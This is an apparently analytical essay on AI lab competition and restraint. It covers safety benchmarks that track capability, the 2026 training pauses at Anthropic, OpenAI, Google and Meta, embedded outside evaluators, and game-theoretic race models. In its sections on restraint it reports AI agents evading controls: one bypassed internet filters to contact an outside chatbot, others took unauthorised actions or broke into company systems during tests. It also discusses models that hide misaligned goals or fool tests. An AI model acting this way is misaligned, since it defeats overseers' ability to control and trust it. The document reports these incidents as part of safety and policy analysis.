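Whether or not Anthropic misled people, the harm depends on how OpenAI responded to Claude 3. Suppose OpenAI launched its next model three months early in response. It probably couldn't have shortened training, because the new model needed to beat Claude 3. It could have cut safety testing, which would mean that Claude 3 had put harmful pressure on a rival, or it could have spent less time polishing the product, which would do little harm. Only OpenAI's internal schedules could show which of these happened, if either did.

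Leaked know-how was probably a minor problem. Claude 3 appeared a year after GPT-4 and some weeks after Google's Gemini Ultra, so OpenAI may have had little to learn from it. One defender of the release guessed that such leaks would bring AGI forward by three months in the worst case, but gave no calculation.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Even a real speed-up could be worth accepting if it made enough safety work possible. Judging this requires distinguishing safety progress from improvements that would have come with a more capable model anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tested how well AI safety benchmarks make this distinction. The title refers to presenting capability gains as safety gains.

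The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the single combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it served as its capabilities score. They then ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated the correlation between the rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

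| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | It gives answers of the kind people prefer | 79% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It avoids social stereotypes | −37% |
| Tree of Attacks with Pruning | It resists prompts that another AI writes to get round its safeguards | −43% |
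| Sycophancy | It doesn't simply repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 68% with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured capability. The formula used to score a benchmark could matter more than the subject it tested. Of two common measures of how well a model judges its own uncertainty, one had a 96% correlation with the model's accuracy and the other had a 20% correlation.

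A higher TruthfulQA score is therefore little evidence that a lab's safety team achieved anything, because a bigger model would probably have scored higher anyway. However, the study doesn't show that safety research makes models more capable, because a correlation across finished models can't be used to determine how any technique affected the speed of progress. The negative correlations may be more worrying for a lab that speeds up development, since they suggest that problems such as sycophancy grow as models improve.

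Later research supports the warning, with some qualifications. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Model rankings on ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to one another, although the relationship with capability was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, or wrongly refuses harmless ones, were exceptions. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024. BBQ's accuracy score, often the only bias result that companies report for a new model, was more closely related to reasoning than to other tests of bias.

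Correlations from small samples can also be misleading. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a test in which models judge whether records of an AI agent's actions are unsafe. Across nine models, the share of harmless records a model recognised had an 85% correlation with its score on a test of general knowledge. Across 20 models, the correlation was only 16%. Some of the correlations that Ren and colleagues found across 26 models might therefore change if more models were included.

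There is also evidence that safety work makes AI systems safer than capability gains alone would. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports that training aimed at safe behaviour made agents less vulnerable by substantially more than general gains in capability would predict. Similarly, the experiment in which Claude agents repaired known failures in small models compared methods on the same model, so a bigger model could not explain the improvement.

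### The acceleration since 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the field's best score on its capabilities index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The new rate was about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 8.

Claude 3 came out only a month before the change and may have helped cause it, but so may two other developments from around the same time. Labs began to use reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length before answering, and investment in AI grew enormously. Either could have raised the index without Claude 3, and each contributed to the other, because better models attracted investment, which paid for more training. Anthropic's effect is hard to separate from theirs because we can't observe how AI would have developed without the company.

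METR's 1.9-fold figure for Anthropic's own models looks similar but is a separate result. It comes closer to identifying a cause, AI's help with the research, but it doesn't measure how fast the other labs would have moved if Anthropic had not existed.

Current data are more useful for measuring how much the best available model depends on one company. Because OpenAI had matched Anthropic on Epoch's index by November 2026, the best public score would have been about the same if Anthropic had kept its model private. But OpenAI might have worked more slowly without such a close competitor, an effect that benchmark scores can't measure.

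### Whether safety work can repay three months

Suppose a lab brings AGI forward by three months, and each month of safety work by the whole field in the final years before AGI lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points. Losing those three months then raises the risk by 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 percentage points.

The lab has a 30% chance of building AGI. If it does, its safety work, which nobody else would have done, lowers the risk by 4 points. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 4, or 1.2 points, so the lab has done slightly more harm than good. If its rivals copy enough of the work to lower their own risk by 2 points, that adds 0.7 × 2, or 1.4 points. This brings the total benefit to 2.6 points, which more than makes up for the three months.

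The result also depends on which months the world loses. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have only half as long to use the systems at each level of capability before better ones replace them. This kind of speedup removes months when researchers have powerful models to study and to help them. GPT-3 may instead have started the whole sequence sooner without making it much shorter, in which case the lost months were ones when researchers had only weak models. If each of those months was worth 0.1 points, losing three would amount to only 0.3 points.

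Amodei thinks researchers can learn far more from current models than from those of 2023. If he is right, losing a month of research time because Anthropic speeds up AI development now does much more harm than losing a month because its founders sped it up in 2020.

If late months are worth 0.5 points each and rivals copy nothing, the lab breaks even when it brings AGI forward by 2.4 months, or about ten weeks. A lab that brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, Christiano's estimate for ChatGPT, would do more good than harm. The commenter's range of 8 to 16 weeks includes the break-even point. Neither range counts the harm from pressure on rivals or from new developers entering the race, and the commenter was especially worried about Google and Microsoft joining in.

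The critics' guess about OpenAI involves a much larger speedup. If OpenAI brought AGI itself forward by three years, the loss would be 3.6 points even at 0.1 points a month, more than the safety work in the example could offset with rivals' help. But the guess is about a chatbot rather than AGI, and competitors that started later might have partly caught up by using better chips.

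## Whether labs keep to restraint when it is costly, and how rivals respond

A lab that has brought AGI closer can regain some of the lost time by slowing down later, when researchers have more capable models to study. Slowing down takes money and staff time, and the lab may lose its lead. Several labs slowed down in 2026, which provides evidence of how much labs will give up and what their rivals do in the meantime.

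### A weaker promise, then a year of pauses

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would then have to delay development until it could argue strongly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it lost the lead.

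Suppose a lab is two months ahead and needs six months to make its next model safe. Under the old promise, it would wait six months and end up four months behind. Under the new one, it waits two months, until its rival catches up, and may then continue with four months of safety work undone. If the rival follows the same rule, the rival doesn't have to wait either. Labs therefore have to wait least when the race is closest. Anthropic argues that a lone pause would hand the lead to less careful developers.

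In June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. A day later, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Within three months, both companies had paused some of their work without waiting for a government.

| When (2026) | Lab | What it held back | Stated reason | Cost | What outsiders could see | What rivals did |
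|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos, for about four months | Too dangerous for the public | Part of a lead of several months | That the model was unreleased, but not when it was ready | OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March and GPT-5.5 in April |
| July–August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | "Great cost and delays" | OpenAI's own account | Anthropic also paused some training |
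| August | Anthropic | Some training of unreleased models, for several weeks; new product features | Unauthorised actions by Claude in tests | About 150 product engineers moved | Anthropic's own account | OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models, until it had better safeguards | Agents that evaded its controls | "Real competitive cost" | OpenAI's own account | Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October |
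| September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Unauthorised behaviour | One skipped model | The missing release, but not the test results | Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days later |
| By September | Meta | Launch of a Muse model | Safety and security | A later launch | The company's own account | Other labs kept releasing models |
| November–January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Better security and alignment, with no incident | More than 100 extra staff moved | Anthropic's own account | OpenAI proposed shared limits the day Anthropic publicised the delay |
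| From November | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to develop more capable ones, for 14 days | Time to examine the model | Slower research | Anthropic's own account | Too early to tell |

The evidence for these cases varies in quality. Amodei himself estimated the cost of holding back Mythos in a post on X, which the technology blog Tech Trenches quotes. The evidence for Meta's delay is a remark by its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who mentioned it while implying that the industry had no need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

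The fullest account is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the Hugging Face attack, the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It reviewed each workload before deciding whether to restart it. On 18 August a significant number of workloads were still paused, although Fortune (2026) noted that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run ten days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

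OpenAI's September pause had a different immediate cause. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past the company's internet filters and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other work with its most capable models. The August safeguards were evidently not enough, but the company stopped again when it learned this.

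### What the restraint cost

Some of this restraint took substantial engineering time away from other work. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). At OpenAI, a quarter of production engineering projects stopped while engineers worked to secure the company's systems, Greg Brockman said in Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

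OpenAI also took on a monitoring cost that continues after the two-week pause. It estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. If OpenAI is still paying for this a year from now, when the Hugging Face attack is no longer in the news, that will be better evidence of its commitment than the pause was.

Postponing a training run can also delay its completion by less than the length of the postponement. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January but continued smaller research projects, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. If those projects and outside research doubled training efficiency every six months, a 12-week run postponed by six weeks would take only about 10 weeks, so the lab would finish about four weeks late instead of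 six.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's view that six weeks is a long time in an industry where leading American labs are often only a few months apart. Even four weeks would be about a third of a three-month lead. That is a real sacrifice for a company that wants to stay ahead, though it is only a small part of the year or two that Amodei thinks alignment research needs.

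It also matters whether a lab holds back a model's release or its training. If it holds back only the release, the public can't misuse the model, but the lab's researchers can still use it to build the next one, as Anthropic's did. The Indian Express describes three unreleased models that METR found at Anthropic, which finished training in July, August–September and September–October. Staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

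Two of those models finished training in the months around Anthropic's summer pause and Amodei's September call to slow down, which shows how much a lab can pause while still moving quickly. The pause may still have been genuine, since Anthropic had said only that it paused some training. Holding back Mythos, GPT-6.1 Astra or Muse did little to address worries about recursive self-improvement unless the lab also limited its own use of the model.

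Anthropic's 14-day rule is meant to address this problem. If each internal model helps build the next, and they would otherwise arrive six weeks apart, a 14-day wait for each one means a quarter fewer models a year. Sambad English reports that Anthropic also limited internal use of one model while testing continued.

### Whether rivals filled the gap

Google is the clearest case. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised Gemini 3.5 Pro for June, but the company missed that date and eventually dropped the model. Meanwhile, it reorganised its DeepMind lab and several leaders of the Gemini project left, according to The Korea Times' *Google announces Gemini 4 flagship AI model after months of delays* (2026). On 30 September, two days after news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon to try to catch up.

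On 28 October, Google announced a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. It said Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index with a score of 59 (PYMNTS, *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*). OpenAI and Anthropic had led that index for most of the year. In November, Google made Carbon available to developers, businesses and consumers, and introduced two more Gemini 4 models, Neon and Hydrogen (Google, *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026*, 2026).

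Google moved ahead while OpenAI was holding back, but the pause probably didn't cause this. Building a flagship model takes months, and Google was already trying to recover from its own delays. Showing that Google exploited the pause would require evidence that it brought forward a training run or a release after hearing about OpenAI's troubles. Google's lead was also brief. Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November and was ahead again on the same index by late November.

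Google DeepMind and OpenAI had supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, yet models came out faster after it than before. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* ("The AI race speeds up", 2026) counts 12 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November, and 44 since the start of the year. That is about two a week in those six weeks, up from 0.8 a week earlier in the year. The count includes small, cheap models that may add nothing to the danger, and the companies had probably planned most of these releases before September. Still, nothing in the count suggests that the labs were waiting for one another.

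OpenAI also soon released a successor to the model it had shelved. GPT-6.2 Astra was one of its three releases in those six weeks, so customers waited at most seven weeks beyond the start of October. If OpenAI used that time to correct the unauthorised behaviour, a short delay achieved what a safety delay should. Outsiders can't tell whether it did that or only found a version that performed better on the tests.

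Labs have little reason to slow down if they can't see what their rivals are doing. OpenAI says that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Suppose a lab values slowing down together with its rival at +6, slowing down alone at −4 and carrying on at 0. If it sees a 40% chance that its rival will slow down too, slowing down is worth 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, the same as carrying on, so it should slow down only if it thinks the chance is higher. A lab that would prefer both to slow down may therefore carry on because it puts the chance at 30%. If that estimate is too low, evaluators inside both labs could correct it without changing what either lab wants.

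### Embedded evaluators as a test of the race to the top

If responsible practice at one lab pushes rivals to adopt it, admitting outside evaluators should be a good example. On 12 September, Amodei promised to admit them to Anthropic, with access like its own employees have. Within hours, Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic took about a month to deliver on its commitment. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without the company's approval. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic may remove certain kinds of information, but METR can publicly object to a removal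 without revealing what it concerned.

Only METR has this much freedom. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier by reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, 65 days after Altman's promise. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out the terms, which the table compares with METR's position at Anthropic.

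| Evaluator | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Over four months, find out whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
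| METR at OpenAI | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run at first, less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Over six weeks, examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the internals of models to monitor and debug training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

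Both companies therefore had agreements with outside evaluators by December, but OpenAI had not provided the access that Altman promised. In WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four groups assessing OpenAI can read its internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

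That last gap matters most for restraint, because an evaluator who studies one training run may learn a lot about the model but won't know whether another run continued during a pause.

OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to withdraw quietly. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

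The race to the top led OpenAI to voluntarily do more than it had before. But its version was weaker than Anthropic's, and Altman made his promise too quickly to fit the mechanism Amodei describes, in which job candidates tell a company why they turned it down. The promise came after the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the public, and OpenAI connects its programme with the White House accord it signed in late September. Pressure from the public and the government may have mattered as much as Anthropic's example.

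Anthropic also needed some pushing. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, and that Anthropic became more open during negotiations. METR proposed standards for private staff interviews and timely publication the day before Anthropic announced their arrangement. An independent organisation that can refuse bad terms may raise standards as much as a rival lab that offers good terms.

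Limited first releases seem to have spread too. In April, Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public. OpenAI later gave Astra first to a restricted group of customers, and Google offered Argon first to selected cybersecurity partners. But Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months, while Google seems to have made Argon generally available after about two weeks. Rivals can therefore adopt a lab's practice while delaying their own releases much less.

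### Was Anthropic's delay real?

Amodei publicised the pretraining delay on 30 November. Tech Trenches argues for distrusting it, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see when training begins, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before the company listed its shares.

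Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October in the prospectus for its share offering, which stated that the company had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month". The disclosure appeared among the risk factors, along with a warning that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors. The shares began trading on 19 November, and on 30 November Amodei presented the delay as an example of responsible conduct. The blog argues that Anthropic described the delay to investors as a risk and to everyone else as leadership.

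The delay hurt the share price little, if at all. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. Tech Trenches acknowledges that funds had to buy the shares that day because the company was joining a major index, so nobody can say how much the essay contributed to the rise.

The blog also cites Anthropic's leaked draft bill, which would have let a court halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Six weeks later Amodei was proposing much broader powers. He may have changed his mind, or Anthropic may propose weaker rules when it expects them to be adopted.

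But the prospectus is also the best evidence that the delay happened. US law lets investors sue over a materially false statement in such a document without proving that the company meant to deceive them, and Tech Trenches concedes that Anthropic therefore probably did delay something. The date also counts against the cynical reading, because Anthropic disclosed the delay before it sold any shares, so buyers could take the cost into account. The company may still have timed the publicity to suit itself.

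Legal risk makes only the basic claim more credible. An investor might sue if Anthropic had never planned to start in November, but probably wouldn't sue because the company spent the six weeks on mediocre alignment research. Anthropic reports that it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which suggests that there was plenty to do, but that number doesn't show that the remaining weaknesses are minor.

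Outsiders could check more than Tech Trenches acknowledges. The six METR employees at Anthropic have access comparable to that of the company's risk teams and can publish on its safety practices. They could look at the old training schedule, report when pretraining starts and examine a sample of the jobs that used a new model during its first 14 days. They would have to judge whether each job counted as safety work, which is exempt from the wait. Anthropic has not announced that anyone will do this, and until someone does, its claim about the delay is credible but unaudited.

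Observers could learn much more about Anthropic from the delay if it were audited. Suppose an observer thinks the company is equally likely to be sincere or mainly interested in its image. If a sincere company would announce a delay like this 80% of the time and an insincere one 50% of the time, the announcement raises the observer's confidence that the company is sincere from 50% to only 62%. If an outsider instead confirms a costly delay, which a sincere company would carry out 60% of the time and an insincere one 10%, that confidence rises to 86%.

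### Restraint before and after an accident

Most of the 2026 pauses followed something going wrong. Anthropic's summer pause came after two incidents it had reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's September pause followed further trouble with its agents. Its August pause had a second cause, because the company had also found preliminary evidence that Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability.

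Labs don't always pause after an incident. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking skills, and that Google disclosed this only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Meta reported in August that its Muse model had also broken into another company's systems, but it isn't clear whether this led to the delay that Zuckerberg mentioned.

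Two cases were preventive. Anthropic held back Mythos because of what the model could do, and Amodei says that no incident or credible concern about one prompted the pretraining delay. But the delay came after a summer in which several labs' models had broken into other organisations' systems. It is hard to know whether Anthropic would have delayed pretraining without those break-ins.

OpenAI held back the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns about the model's unauthorised behaviour. If AGI arrived without an accident first, restraint would have to work this way, because a lab could learn of the danger only from its own tests and employees. That requires tests that a capable model can't fool and employees who feel free to speak. OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers may discourage others there from speaking up, whatever its reasons.

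If labs slow down mainly after accidents, they will not slow down when it matters most. Accidents expose models that pursue the wrong goals clumsily, but a model that hides such goals well causes no incident until it is too late. Suppose a visible accident has a 60% chance of happening before AGI, and the risk of catastrophe is 15% if it happens and 35% if it does not. The total risk is then 0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 35%, or 23%. The cases with no accident contribute 14 of those 23 percentage points, and a lab that waits for an accident before slowing down does nothing to reduce that share.

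But the accidents of 2026 have already happened, and some of what labs learned from them will apply to less visible dangers. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever Astra uses tools, whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Such a rule works without a new accident to prompt it, as long as the lab doesn't relax it when people forget the last accident or a rival pulls ahead.

Preventive restraint is easier for a lab that has a lead over its rivals. Anthropic was months ahead when it held back Mythos, while Google spent the autumn trying to catch up. Anthropic's pretraining delay is more encouraging because OpenAI was close behind at the time. The delay also went further than Anthropic's own weakened policy seems to have required, which suggests that a lab's written promises are a poor guide to whether it will do more or less than it promised.

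Anthropic will have to decide by January whether to begin training. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the company's progress on safety and security. If Google or OpenAI has moved well ahead by then, extending the delay will be a much bigger sacrifice than announcing it was.

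## Whether fewer developers would be safer than many

A lab can slow down more easily when it has no close rival that could overtake it, which is the main argument for having fewer developers. The main argument against it is that if a lab had no rivals, fewer people would be able to catch its mistakes or limit its power.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) sets out a much-cited model of such a race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team also chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise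 causes a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the others. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

The larger the maximum *µ*, the more skill matters compared with taking risks. The best team can often win without skipping precautions when *µ* is large, but when it is small, almost any team can win by taking fewer precautions than the rest.

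Armstrong and colleagues look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices that no team could improve on by changing its own. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so it gains ε × *se*/*µ*. The extra danger costs it something only if it wins, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when

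*s* = *µ* / (*en*)

Extra teams make this race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win. Cutting corners helps a team's chances as much as before, but the team is less likely to be the one whose AI fails as a result.

If every team knows all the capabilities, only the gap Δ between the best two matters. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the second team can win by setting its own at *s* − Δ, which gives it a payoff of *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can therefore set *s* no higher than Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to undercut it.

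The following table gives the full results, where *k* = *e*(*n* − 1) + 1. Safety can't go above 1, and the risk in the top row is zero once *µ* reaches *en*.

| What each team knows | The winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | *µ* / (*en*) | 1 − *µ* / (*en*) |
| Only its own capability, *x* | *x* / *k* | 1 − *nµ* / ((*n* + 1)*k*) if *µ* < *k*; otherwise (*k*/*µ*)ⁿ / (*n* + 1) |
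| Every team's capability | Δ / *e* | 1 − *µ* / (*e*(*n* + 1)) if *µ* < *e*; otherwise the same plus (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹ / (*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) |

Suppose *µ* and *e* are both 1 and no team knows its own capability or any other team's. Two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, so the risk is 50%. Five teams each choose 1/5, so the risk is 80%. If every team knows all the capabilities, the average gap between the two most capable teams is 1/3 with two teams and 1/6 with five, so the risk is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. The next table adds two cases with less enmity.

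| Enmity and maximum capability | Teams | Risk if nobody knows any capabilities | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

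More teams usually mean more risk, except when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Reducing enmity always lowers the risk, and can lower it as much as merging teams does. When *µ* is 1 and everyone knows all the teams' capabilities, halving the enmity among five teams lowers the risk from 83% to 67%, about the same effect as cutting the number of teams from five to two. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or agreeing on common aims.

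The paper's most surprising result is that teams take the fewest risks when they know nothing about anyone's capability. Today's labs publish benchmark scores, so they are closest to the last column, although they can hide unreleased models. Comparing models by perplexity, as Pachocki proposes, could lead labs to take more risks, since a lab that learns its rival is just behind may cut its testing. But the paper's model leaves out agreements that depend on checking what a rival does. Outside evaluators could report that a lab was keeping to a safety rule without revealing how capable its best model was.

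### Which labs merge

The result for known capabilities also implies that some mergers would make the race more dangerous. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and *e* is 1. The leader is ahead by 0.1, so its safety is 0.1 and the risk is 90%. If the top two teams merge with a combined capability of 0.9, their lead is 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. If the second and third merge instead, and pooling resources raises their capability to 0.85, the leader's margin shrinks to 0.05 and the risk rises to 95%.

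Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real labs, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that any team could make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough, so a team with no rivals would do so and the risk would be zero. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject this assumption, because they think nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe at any speed. In their view, a single developer would help mainly because development would be easier to stop.

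The model also leaves out a "race to the top," in which developers attract staff or customers by being careful. Competition in the model can therefore only make teams less safe.

### When any developer's failure is enough

In the model, only the first AI can cause a disaster, but if other developers build their own, each may add to the risk. If each developer has an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 5% with one developer and about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) with five.

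The developers' risks are probably not independent. Labs train similar models on overlapping data, read the same research, and hire each other's staff, so a flaw in one lab's method may also be present in the others. If all five developers would fail for the same reason, the total risk is still 5%. If a shared flaw causes a catastrophe 2.5% of the time, and separate flaws make up the rest of each developer's 5%, the total risk is about 14%.

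Developers can also affect each other's risk. A lab may learn from a rival's accident, but competition could push each lab's risk above 5%. The calculation shows why the number of developers might matter, but it probably overstates how much merging them would reduce the risk if they stayed as careful as before.

### Racing towards a disaster that everyone fears

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the risk of a disaster, however severe, does not stop developers from racing when the disaster would hurt everyone equally. In his model, two players race to deploy AGI. *V* is the value of a safe AGI, *π* is the chance that it is safe, *D* is each player's loss from a disaster, and *I* is the cost of deploying. The player who comes second gets a share *S* of the value.

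Payoff from being first = (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*

Payoff from being second = *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Being first is better whenever *V* is above *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is. But the first player expects to gain only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)*π*). Tan calls the range between these two values the *suicide region*, because players there deploy even though they expect to lose.

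For example, if *π* is 0.8, *D* is 100, *I* is 10 and *S* is 0, the suicide region runs from 12.5 to 37.5. If AGI is worth 20, the expected payoff is −14 for deploying first and −20 for coming second. Each player would therefore rather deploy first, although both would be better off if neither deployed. Raising *D* to 1,000 raises the region's upper limit to 262.5 but gives the players no more reason to wait.

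A lab that considers itself more careful than its rival has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's has 70%, going first is worth another 0.1 × *D* to it, or 10 points when *D* is 100. It would then want to deploy first even if AGI itself were worth almost nothing to it. Tan calls this extra incentive the *saviour premium* and notes that Amodei, Musk and Altman have all justified their companies' work this way. The earlier argument for a careful lab to compete treats its greater care as a benefit to the world, but Tan shows how several labs that each believe they are more careful could all deploy too early.

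Tan's result holds only if the rival is about to deploy anyway. In the example, a lab that could persuade its rival to wait would be choosing between −14 for deploying and 0 for waiting, so it would wait. Tan cites a 2025 finding by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that mutual restraint can be stable if players choose before the race begins and the harm from misalignment would outweigh the benefit of being first. He also predicts that accidents short of extinction won't deter anyone. In 2026, labs paused some of their work after accidents, which is evidence against the strongest version of this claim, but they may act differently if they believe a rival is weeks away from AGI.

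The model needs only two players, so consolidating from five labs to two wouldn't end this kind of race, but sharing the prize could. If the second player were guaranteed 40% of the value in the example, both limits of the suicide region would be 62.5, so the region would disappear. Tan also recommends making a developer pay for the harm its AI causes. Damages couldn't be collected if everyone died, but he thinks liability could still deter a developer that couldn't tell in advance whether a failure would be survivable.

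*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, explains why restraint might be possible before it is too late. It starts from a payoff table that supporters of racing might accept. Two countries get 3 points each if neither races and 2 each if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country is therefore better off racing, whatever the other does.

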